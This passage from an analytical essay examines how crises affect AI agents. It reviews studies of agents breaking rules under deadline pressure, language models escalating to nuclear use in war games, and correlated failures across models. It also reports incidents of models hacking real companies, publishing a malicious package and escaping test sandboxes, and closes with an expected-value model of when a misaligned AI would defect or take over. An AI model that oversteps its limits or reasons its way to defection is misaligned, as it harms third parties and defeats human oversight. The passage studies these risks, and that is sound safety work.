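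Their preliminary experiment tests this idea most directly. They asked agents to plan trips and lengthened the work from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, without corrections along the way. In another version they made the tools unreliable, with service errors, partial answers and small format changes. Both changes reduced the share of requirements the plans met, and the drop was larger for users' explicit demands than for common-sense requirements. Nobody had told the agents that anything was urgent. The result fits the distribution-shift half of the flood story, but it can't show whether the agents gave up the requirements or lost track of them.

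For the main experiment, Jiang and Tang adapted three existing tests of agents (trip planning, web tasks and tool use) and added a medical scenario. They gave the agents strict rules and then set tasks that conflicted with them. For example, an agent that was not allowed to book flights got a request that only a flight could meet in time. Some tasks were impossible within the rules, and the right answer to those was to refuse and explain why.

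Under high pressure, all five models followed fewer rules. GPT-4o's compliance rate fell from 71% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 69% to 47%, but Llama-3-70B's fell only from 43% to 40%. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents deliberately trade safety for success. Their figures support this for GPT-4o, which reached its goals 69% of the time under pressure, up from 61%. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and also reached its goals less often, which looks more like poor performance under pressure than a deliberate trade.

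They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because stronger models construct better excuses. Their evidence is a score that GPT-4o gave to each model's written reasoning, and GPT-4o scored its own reasoning highest. The stronger models' rule-following did fall further under pressure, but it started much higher. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed more rules under high pressure than any of the three weaker models did under low pressure.

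One of Jiang and Tang's examples raises a doubt about whether the pressure comes from the situation or from the wording. An agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". When they removed the urgent wording and left everything else the same, the agent apologised and said that no permitted route was available. In this case, the lack of a permitted route was not enough on its own to make the agent break the rule. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that their main experiment applies pressure through text such as urgency cues.

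Neither repeating the rules prominently in the instructions nor asking GPT-4o to check its own plan reduced its drop under pressure. Hiding the urgent messages and tool failures from the part of the system that plans nearly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop, from 22 percentage points to 12.5, but helped GPT-4o only slightly.

### When breaking the rule pays

A later paper from the same group, *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026), turns the idea into a formula. Leaving out a term for how sensitive each model is, it says:

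pressure = (work still needed ÷ resources left) × urgency

The agent then chooses the action with the lowest loss, where

loss = pressure × chance that the action fails + penalty for breaking a rule

An agent that follows this recipe breaks the rule when

pressure × (chance that obeying fails − chance that breaking the rule fails) > penalty

The paper says an agent breaks a rule when the pressure exceeds the penalty, but this is correct only if obeying is certain to fail and breaking the rule is certain to work. More generally, the agent breaks the rule when the pressure, multiplied by how much breaking the rule reduces the chance of failure, exceeds the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 2. On an ordinary day the hospital's agent needs 10 steps and has 40 left, so the pressure is 10/40, or 0.25, and the agent obeys whatever the chances of failure are. In the flood, failing tools double the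 work to 20 steps, the deadline leaves room for 5, and an anxious director adds an urgency factor of 1.5, so the pressure is 20/5 × 1.5, or 6. If obeying would fail 90% of the time and breaking the rule 10%, the product is 6 × 0.8, or 4.8, and the agent buys from the unapproved supplier.

If a technician repairs the approval tool so that obeying fails only 30% of the time, the left side drops to 1.2 and the agent follows the rules, although the deadline and the director have not changed. If the formula is roughly right, urgency is dangerous mainly when the authorized way to do the task has stopped working.

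The formula has little independent support so far. Jiang and colleagues say their equations are conceptual and not meant for computing exact values. They describe the same modified tests and medical scenario as the earlier paper, and their results table repeats its figures, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The table doesn't report separate results for the medical scenario, which is the setting most like a disaster.

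### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine had only a 40-turn limit.

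The deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against the other models and usually went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. On Payne's scale, where 450 is the first use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 is full nuclear war, its median peak rose from 175 to 900. Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at about 850, a threat against cities, with or without a deadline. In 20 of the 21 games at least one side used nuclear weapons, and no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something.

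The deadline may not have caused GPT-5.2's change. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully isolate their effect. The scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, the enemy might launch within hours and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, defeat would mean prison or execution, and the text included the instruction that "all options must be considered". An instruction like that might change a model's choice even without a deadline.

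The game's rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a newsletter post, argues that the models were therefore following the rules, not being hawkish. This is a fair objection to the finding that no model made concessions. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 held back in the games without a deadline, where the same rules penalized restraint.

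Another criticism concerns a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. This rule caused two of the three full nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had in both cases chosen a drastic action short of full nuclear war. Gemini 3 Flash chose the third. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this result. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the study as more carefully caveated than most headlines suggested, and calls it sweeping to claim that the study proves AI will necessarily open dangerous new routes to escalation.

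None of these responses is a replication, and the closest check used a very different method. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about 76 crisis scenarios. Each model advised a real nuclear-armed country and chose between no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Some versions of each question included extra sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option. These sentences raised the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and made no significant difference for the other five.

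The results differ greatly from those of Payne's games, and the set-up probably explains much of the difference. The models in Jensen and colleagues' study answered a single question, with no opponent, score or losing position to escape from, and the added sentences contained no deadline. Both studies are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis, and a single question is less like a war that develops over weeks than Payne's games are.

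Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. The five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. With this much variation, 21 games are a weak basis for describing any model's character. An official who asks an AI adviser once during a crisis may also get an answer that it would not repeat.

### Still trying to finish the job

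The agents that broke rules under pressure mostly did so to complete the work people had given them. That is malfunction rather than defection, even when the agent deliberately broke the rule.

The self-proliferation tasks in PropensityBench come closest to an exception. Under pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 52.8% of these tasks on average, and the forbidden actions included copying oneself, dominating other agents and evading detection. But in every scenario the forbidden action was also a shortcut to the assigned task, so an agent that wanted to spread would have scored the same as one that wanted to finish its work. Sehwag and colleagues also found that all six kinds of pressure raised rule-breaking, in broadly similar patterns. If the agents had mainly cared about their own survival, the threat of replacement should have raised it more than deadlines and shortages did.

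The harm can still be serious, because an agent that switches off a monitoring system to meet a deadline leaves people without monitoring, whatever its intent. A war or flood could produce many such breaches, but these experiments don't show whether they would happen at the same time. That depends on whether different models fail in the same situations, and the agent tests examined one agent at a time, while Payne's models played against each other. The results also don't show how a system that was deliberately waiting for an opportunity would behave, because none of the tests was designed to reveal one.

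### Whether newer models do better

Developers have released several generations of models since these tests, so the percentages describe systems that many organisations no longer use. Comparisons within each study show mixed progress. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of PropensityBench tasks under pressure, against 46.1% for the older GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%, slightly worse than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and was ten times as likely as that model to use the forbidden tool before any pressure began. Across all twelve models, general ability had almost no correlation (0.10) with rule-breaking, which suggests that differences in how companies train their models matter more.

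The nuclear studies can't be compared directly, so the apparent improvement between them may not be real. Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's study, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use them in the study by Jensen and colleagues. GPT-5.2, the same model in both studies, also looked far more restrained in the second.

A fair test would run current models on the same tasks and add the neutral reminders that PropensityBench lacks. Even then, a low score would be hard to interpret. The benchmark is public, so developers can train models on similar scenarios. The test is also fairly easy to recognise, because the safe tool fails every time while messages arrive from increasingly senior managers. Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than they would in a flood. Real outages aren't staged, so records of what deployed agents did during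 them would be stronger evidence.

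## Why many systems could fail in the same way

A flood that leads one hospital's ordering agent to buy from an unapproved supplier could do the same at every hospital along the river. If forty hospitals use the same product, their agents have had the same training, face the same broken approval tool and read the same ministry circular on the same morning. When one makes a mistake, the others will probably make it too.

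### What the systems have in common

The most obvious reason many systems could fail in the same way is that they may be copies of one model. Copies have the same weights, the numbers set during training, so a situation that makes one fail will tend to make the others fail too. Their behavior can still differ, because language models choose their words partly at random and each copy has its own instructions and records.

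Different models can also share training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes when this makes them fail together. Sometimes a model fails because of random choices made during training, even though the data contains enough to get the case right. Training again with new random choices may then produce a model that succeeds. At other times the data contains no example of that kind, so every model trained on it lacks the same information, and only more data helps, however many models a company trains.

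Suppose one example in 10,000 concerns a hospital in a flood, and a dataset holds 10,000 examples drawn at random. The chance that it contains no flooded hospital is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If five companies train on that dataset, there is a 37% chance that none of their models trains on one. If each company collected its own dataset of the same size, the chance that all five datasets lacked one would be 0.37^5, or about 0.7%. Real language models learn from far more text, and the proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers. But wars and disasters are rare, and no dataset contains what is new about the next one.

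Shared suppliers are another reason many systems could fail in the same way. AI companies rent computing from a few cloud providers and buy safety tests from a few specialists. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure and vendor, surrounding tools and instructions, the method people use to check them, and the standard people check them against. Buying from a second vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestry, but the second vendor's model may still have learned from the same public text.

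A crisis gives many AI systems the same inputs at once. In an ordinary week, thousands of agents handle different orders. If they all have the same blind spot, they run into it at different times, and engineers can repair the damage case by case. In a war, they may all read the same evacuation order, frozen price feed and false report of a burst dam within an hour. A weakness that had caused scattered faults for years could then make them all fail together.

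### One hundred systems and one crisis

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a common cause matters. Take 100 AI systems, and suppose that in any given week each fails with probability 0.01 in calm times and 0.30 in a crisis. A crisis is under way 5% of the time. The average failure rate is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245, or 2.45%

An analyst who knew only this average might treat the failures as independent. The chance that exactly k of the 100 systems fail would then be

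C(100, k) × 0.0245^k × 0.9755^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems from 100. Adding this up for every k from 20 to 100 gives about one in two trillion. The analyst would conclude that 20 joint failures will never happen.

That conclusion is badly wrong. In a crisis, an average of 30 of the 100 systems fail, and the chance that 20 or more fail is 99%. Since a crisis is under way 5% of the time, the overall chance is about 5%, or roughly two or three weeks a year. In this version, the systems still fail independently of one another once the crisis has begun, and all they share is that the crisis makes each of them less reliable.

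Now suppose the systems are copies that always fail or succeed together. The table compares the three cases, which all have the same average failure rate.

| | At least 1 fails | 20 or more fail | 60 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 92% | about 1 in 2 trillion | practically never |
| Crisis as the only common cause | 65% | 5% | about 1 in 40 billion |
| Perfectly matched copies | 2.45% | 2.45% | 2.45% |

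A crisis that only makes every system less reliable causes many failures, but it almost never disables most of the systems. Losing 60 of the 100 also requires something like a single model running 60 of them. The worst outcomes in Christiano's scenario therefore require both a crisis and very similar systems.

In the crisis case, a small correlation between the systems' failures causes the damage. For any two systems it is only 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. An auditor who watched the systems only in calm weeks would measure a failure rate of 1% and no correlation.

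### How often different models make the same mistake

Algorithmic monoculture is the wide use of one model, or of models that share components. Researchers named it by analogy with planting one crop variety in every field. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether language models from different companies form such a monoculture. It analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. It also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs.

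Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

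Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so choosing both would have given a buyer almost no diversity. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

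The comparison with chance makes the models look more alike than they are. Question-writers usually include one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others, so two strangers who both answered wrongly would also pick the same answer more than a third of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. They then scored the pair's shared errors from 0 (no more than expected) to 1 (the maximum possible). The average was about 0.14, well above chance but far from identical behaviour.

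For a crisis, though, this correction removes some of what matters. It shows whether two models resemble each other more than models in general do, so if a misleading question fools nearly every model, it attributes the errors to the question. But if a hospital region's agents all misread the same misleading report, the region would still have forty failures.

Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program. If two texts shrink much more when compressed together than separately, they share patterns, even when their meanings differ. After adjusting for how often each character appears, this measure weakly predicted shared errors on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The rank correlation was −0.216 after allowing for the models' ability and similarity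 of meaning, and it was negative on all ten sets (more similar pairs shared more errors). Excess shared error was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, so choosing dissimilar pairs could roughly halve it. Similarity of meaning, which a person reading the answers would notice, made almost no difference.

Forecasting is closer to what people would ask AI to do in a crisis. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 already settled questions from the prediction site Metaculus and asked each model for the probability of the event. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

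That conclusion goes too far because of how the paper defines an error. It subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If one person answered 40% to every question and another answered 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated. Some of the 0.74 to 0.82 correlation therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were. The human range comes from a different study and may not be comparable. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The models are also a few generations old.

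Better models have been found to make more similar mistakes, but they don't necessarily fail together more often. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions can share a wrong answer on at most 5%, even if their mistakes are identical. Two models that are each wrong on 40%, independently, and that choose the same wrong answer half the time when both are wrong, share one on 8%. In calm conditions, higher accuracy can more than make up for greater similarity, but in a crisis accuracy could drop while the similarity stays.

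### Twenty-seven programmers and 48 AI-written programs

Long before language models existed, engineers discovered that independent work can produce shared faults. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical software safe by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each result. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

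Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification without talking to each other. Every program had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones. The programs were good, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared faults were in a few difficult geometry calculations. The result angered some supporters of using independently written programs to guard against faults, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

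Four decades later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification, the same 200 trial cases and the same million-case test format. Five coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, ran 23 models in all, and each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the trial cases.

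In the main test, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes. But at least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the overlap came from one mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Tools from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages. Changing the tool made little difference. Among pairs of programs that both had faults, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of those from different tools.

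The totals are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs sharing a single mistake that makes each of them fail on the same 419 cases. If three programs voted and each failed on 419 random cases, the wrong answer would win on about one case in two million, but if all three shared the mistake, it would win on all 419. When Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, about 31% had two or more members with the mistake and so failed on all 419 cases. Voting still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed.

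Codex had the best record. None of its eleven programs that passed the trial cases failed in the main test, so a group of only Codex programs would never have failed, whereas nearly a third of all possible groups did. Similar systems share strengths as well as faults, so diversity would have been a disadvantage for a buyer who knew which tool was best. But nobody knows in advance which tool will be best at whatever a crisis demands.

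Testing can't show whether systems fail independently when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for the most reliable software. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, both should fail at once about once in 100 million uses. Checking that would take several hundred million trials, far too many to run if each trial requires a war.

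### One open door and four companies' models

In the summer of 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. All four had used the same testing firm, Irregular, though at first glance the incidents looked like many systems failing at once. Irregular builds simulated networks and asks a model to break in and find a hidden piece of information.

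Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, was the first of these disclosures. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached its database. A few days later, OpenAI (2026) reported the same misconfiguration and said that a model had attacked a real site because it shared the fictional target's name. Meta said its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), and TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) names Irregular as the tester.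 In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May during a test by Irregular, as Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing firm Irregular, treats the public disclosures as one underlying issue that began in a single test scenario. That fits the attacks on the company with the unlucky name, but not every case, since Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code, and 15 real systems installed it. All these cases involved an open internet connection, and most involved a false statement in the instructions.

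So the exposure can fairly be counted as one failure at a shared supplier, but the models responded to it differently, even within one company. Anthropic reports that all four runs of Opus 4.7 came to recognise that the target was real, and none stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded again that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. That may have been luck, because copies of the model that Anthropic restarted from earlier points in the same record usually carried on attacking.

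Two cases that did not involve Irregular suggest the models also had something in common. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access to download tools, but listed some systems as off limits. OpenAI says the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that the other company's agent had left in public. In July, OpenAI's models had also broken out of a sealed test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

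| Case | How the models reached the internet | What they had in common with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google models at Irregular | A misconfiguration the AI companies did not know about | One supplier, and in some cases one real website |
| OpenAI's and another company's models at the UK institute | The testers allowed it | Exceeding the limits to finish a task |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | They broke out through an unknown flaw | Exceeding the limits to finish a task |

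These incidents seem to reflect a shared tendency to push past limits to complete a hacking task, which a common supplier's mistake exposed at several companies. Tests on security models are a poor guide to how other AI agents behave, because the models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. The tendency is also uncommon. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced test runs.

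The incidents did not happen at the same time either. The earliest known case dates from January, though Anthropic found it only in August, and the Gemini break-ins date from May. The disclosures came close together because OpenAI's report on Hugging Face in July led other companies to search their records. The incidents are therefore evidence that models from different companies can fail in the same way, but not that a crisis would trigger that failure in all of them on the same day.

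Anthropic first described its own cases as mainly operational failures. After studying them more closely, it withdrew that description and identified two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly. It found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise, so these cases are malfunctions in the sense used here. A monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it shared the model's blind spot. The reasoning that led the model astray also persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

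### What a mix of models buys

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how well a vote among AI-written programs protects against errors. They collected solutions to 224 programming-contest problems from twelve models in five programming languages. They left out problems that nearly every model solved or failed, since these would not reveal differences. When five programs voted, the share of problems solved correctly rose from 88% to 91%. If the programs' errors had been independent, it would have risen to roughly 95%, so voting achieved 44% of the possible gain. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model.

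Mixing models therefore provides roughly half the protection estimated by a simple calculation. That is still worth having, but it applies to systems that do the same job and can vote on the answer. Most deployed AI systems do different jobs, such as scheduling at a port or detecting fraud at a bank, so they cannot vote. Diversity still helps them by containing faults, since a fault in one model disables only the systems that use it. In the worked example, a rule that no model may run more than 40 of the 100 systems would prevent any single model's fault from disabling 60.

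Using many different models makes it more likely that some system fails in a given week, as the first column of the earlier table shows. At least one of the 100 systems fails in 92% of weeks if they fail independently at the average rate, but in fewer than 3% of weeks if they are matched copies. A country that spread its systems over many models would have more small failures and fewer large ones. It should accept that trade if people can repair small failures but can't survive a large one. The exception is when one failure is enough to cause a disaster, for example if any of several AI systems could launch a weapon on its own. In that case, each additional model makes a disaster more likely.

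A mix of models protects least against problems that come from outside them. Five models that receive the same false flood warning will probably all act on it. The same goes for an ambiguous order from a ministry, which is like an unclear specification. Ghanem argues that different kinds of checks, such as mathematical proofs and conventional programs that follow fixed rules, can restore independence for the types of fault they cover. For example, a rule that no order may exceed ten times last month's would stop a hospital's agent from buying the same drugs three hundred times, whatever model it runs on. It would also block a hundredfold order that a real flood made necessary, so someone has to be able to lift the rule.

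### From shared errors to shared aims

These studies all measure mistakes, such as wrong answers, bad forecasts, faulty geometry and reckless hacking. Christiano's scenario also requires many systems to defect, and none of the studies measures whether different models would share an aim that leads them to do so.

Copies of one model should have much the same aims, because their aims come from the same weights. Christiano's argument about training also applies across different models. If training tends to produce influence-seeking systems, it should do so at every company that trains in a similar way. The studies above make it less surprising that similar training would produce similar results, including unwanted ones.

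Still, shared errors are only weak evidence of shared aims. Models give the same wrong answers partly because some questions invite particular mistakes and the training data has gaps, and neither tells us what a system would do with power. Their behaviour under temptation also varies much more than their exam results. In the PropensityBench tests, some models broke the rules under pressure several times as often as others. Behaviour can also change quickly between models from the same company. When Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. If aims vary this much, some systems would defect in a crisis and many would not.

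AI systems with the same kind of aim won't necessarily cooperate. Two systems that each seek influence for themselves are rivals, and each may gain by reporting the other. Copies of one model are more likely to be allies if each copy counts another copy's gains as its own, but the studies of shared errors provide no evidence on whether copies would do so.

Researchers could test whether different models break rules in the same scenarios, largely with existing data. PropensityBench put twelve models through the same scenarios, and applying Kim and colleagues' method to the individual results would show how much the models' failures overlap. A large overlap would mean that a crisis could push many companies' systems into breaking the same rule at the same time, but it would be weak evidence about whether those systems have hidden aims.

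## How a crisis changes what a misaligned system gains by defecting

An AI system can break a rule under pressure without having a hidden aim, but defecting requires both a hidden aim and a reason to act on it now. A war, disaster or cyberattack can create or remove that reason.

### The condition for defecting

Take a single misaligned system. Let S be the value to it of a successful defection, F the value of trying and failing because people stop it, and C the value of continuing to comply. Let p be its chance of success. The units are arbitrary, since only comparisons matter. A system that defects gets S with probability p and F with probability 1 − p, so on average defecting is worth

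p × S + (1 − p) × F

Defecting pays when this is more than C. Subtracting F from both sides and then dividing by S − F, which is positive because success is worth more than failure, gives

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the chance of success above which defecting is worth the risk. It rises from near zero for a system with nothing to lose to near certainty for a system with a lot to lose and little extra to win.

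Suppose that in calm times a misaligned system values successful defection at S = 100, failed defection at F = 0 and compliance at C = 40, and that its chance of success is p = 0.2. Defecting is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 40/100, or 0.4, so the system complies and looks loyal to outside observers.

The inequality covers only incentives. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists two other prerequisites for a rational takeover attempt: the system must be able to plan in pursuit of goals, and its goals must be of a suitable kind. A system that flatly refuses to deceive its operators won't defect, whatever its incentives. Also, p is the system's own estimate, which may be badly wrong.

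### A distracting war and a destructive one

A crisis can move all four numbers. The table compares calm times with two invented wars.

| | Calm | Distracting war | Destructive war |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, success | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| F, failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, compliance | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| p, chance of success | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Threshold | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Average value of defecting | 20 | 45 | 18 |
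| Does defecting pay? | No | Yes | No |

The distracting war, fought abroad, draws away the engineers and security staff who would notice odd behaviour, so the system's chance of success, p, rises to 0.45. The orderly future is also worth less to the system, because its owner may go bankrupt or the government may take over its work, so C falls to 30. Defecting is now worth 45 and complying 30. The rise in p matters more here, because it would be enough to make the system defect even at the calm threshold. If only C fell, the system would still comply, because its chance of success would be 0.2 and the threshold 0.3.

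When the destructive war reaches the system's home country, bombs destroy two-fifths of the power stations, chip factories and data centres that the system would need after defecting, so S falls to 60. Ministers also ask the system to run rationing and transport, which raises C to 50. Although its chance of success is 1.5 times its peacetime level, defecting is a worse choice than before the war, because the system would now give up 32 units by doing so instead of 20.

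That is only partly reassuring, because this system complies in exchange for power that it might otherwise have tried to seize. Suppose the country rebuilds after the war, so that S returns to 100, and the system keeps enough of its new authority to raise p to 0.6. With C still at 50, the threshold is 0.5, so the system gains by defecting in peacetime. The war would have caused this defection, but a historian who counted only defections during wars would miss it.

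The table is for a system that cares only about the average result, but attitude to risk matters too. If the numbers are amounts of influence, and each extra unit is worth less to the system than the one before, it will be more cautious. If value is proportional to the square root of influence, the threshold in the distracting war rises from 0.30 to 0.55, and the system with a 0.45 chance keeps complying. Developers can't yet determine a model's attitude to risk with any confidence.

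### The price of failure

F is zero throughout the table, but some crises would change it. In a large cyberattack, staff who catch an AI system misbehaving could attribute the behavior to an intruder who took control of it, and they may restore the system instead of retraining it. If this raises F to 25 while S and C keep their calm values, the threshold drops to 15/75, or 0.2, which is exactly the system's chance of success in calm times. Even a small rise in p would then lead it to defect.

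Dependence has a similar effect in war, because an army that relies on a system too heavily to switch it off can't punish it for a failed defection. But governments with emergency powers may react to one bad incident by deleting every copy of a model. If the system values that outcome at −50, its threshold in the distracting war is 80/150, or 0.53, and it complies.

C may also be much lower than 40 to begin with. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay guessed that AI systems in this position would value their best peaceful alternative at close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. If C is 2, the threshold is 0.02, so the system would defect on a 20% chance of success even in calm times, unless it was waiting for a better one. A crisis makes the most difference to systems with enough stake in the existing order to keep them from defecting in normal times, but not when their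 odds improve.

### Why compromise is usually cheaper

Political scientists have long asked why states fight instead of settling, since fighting destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies their answer to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours.

In one bargaining model, two sides dispute a pot of resources. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If d is 20% and each side has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original pot, from fighting. A deal would preserve the 20% that fighting destroys, so any split that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

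More generally, if the AI side wins with probability p, it should accept any share above p(1 − d), and people should accept any deal that leaves them more than (1 − p)(1 − d). The AI side's acceptable shares therefore run from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), a range of width d. (Goldstein's text gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the least people would accept for themselves.) The more destructive the fight, the more room there is for a deal. This is why most conflicts of interest between states never become wars, and it is a general reason to doubt that AI systems would choose catastrophe over some lesser gain.

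In the distracting war, people could keep the system from defecting by raising C from 30 to just over 45. That would be well worth it to avoid a 45% chance of losing control.

Goldstein nevertheless thinks war between AI and humanity is relatively likely, because several of the usual conditions for a settlement would be missing, including agreement about who would win. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 70% and people put it at 30%, with d still at 20%. The AI side then wants at least 56% of the pot, while people will concede at most 44%. With that much destruction, any disagreement of more than 25 percentage points rules out a deal. Goldstein points out that test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, that there has been no earlier conflict of this kind to learn from, and that many people may assume AI systems can never be more than obedient tools. A crisis would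 make the chance of victory even harder to judge, since neither side would know which defences still worked.

A system that has hidden its aims faces another difficulty that the model of two states leaves out. States can negotiate because everyone already knows they have their own interests. To bargain, the system would have to reveal that it wants something its developers did not intend. They might offer it a deal, or they might immediately retrain it. Because revealing its aims would give up its best protection, many deals that would suit both sides may never be proposed.

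### A window that is about to close

A deal that both sides want can fail if one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem, and it often arises from a shift in the balance of power. The weakening side knows that its rival can reopen any bargain after growing stronger, so it may prefer to fight before then. Goldstein's examples include Germany's decision to go to war in 1914, which some scholars attribute to a desire to stop Russia's relative power from growing, and Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

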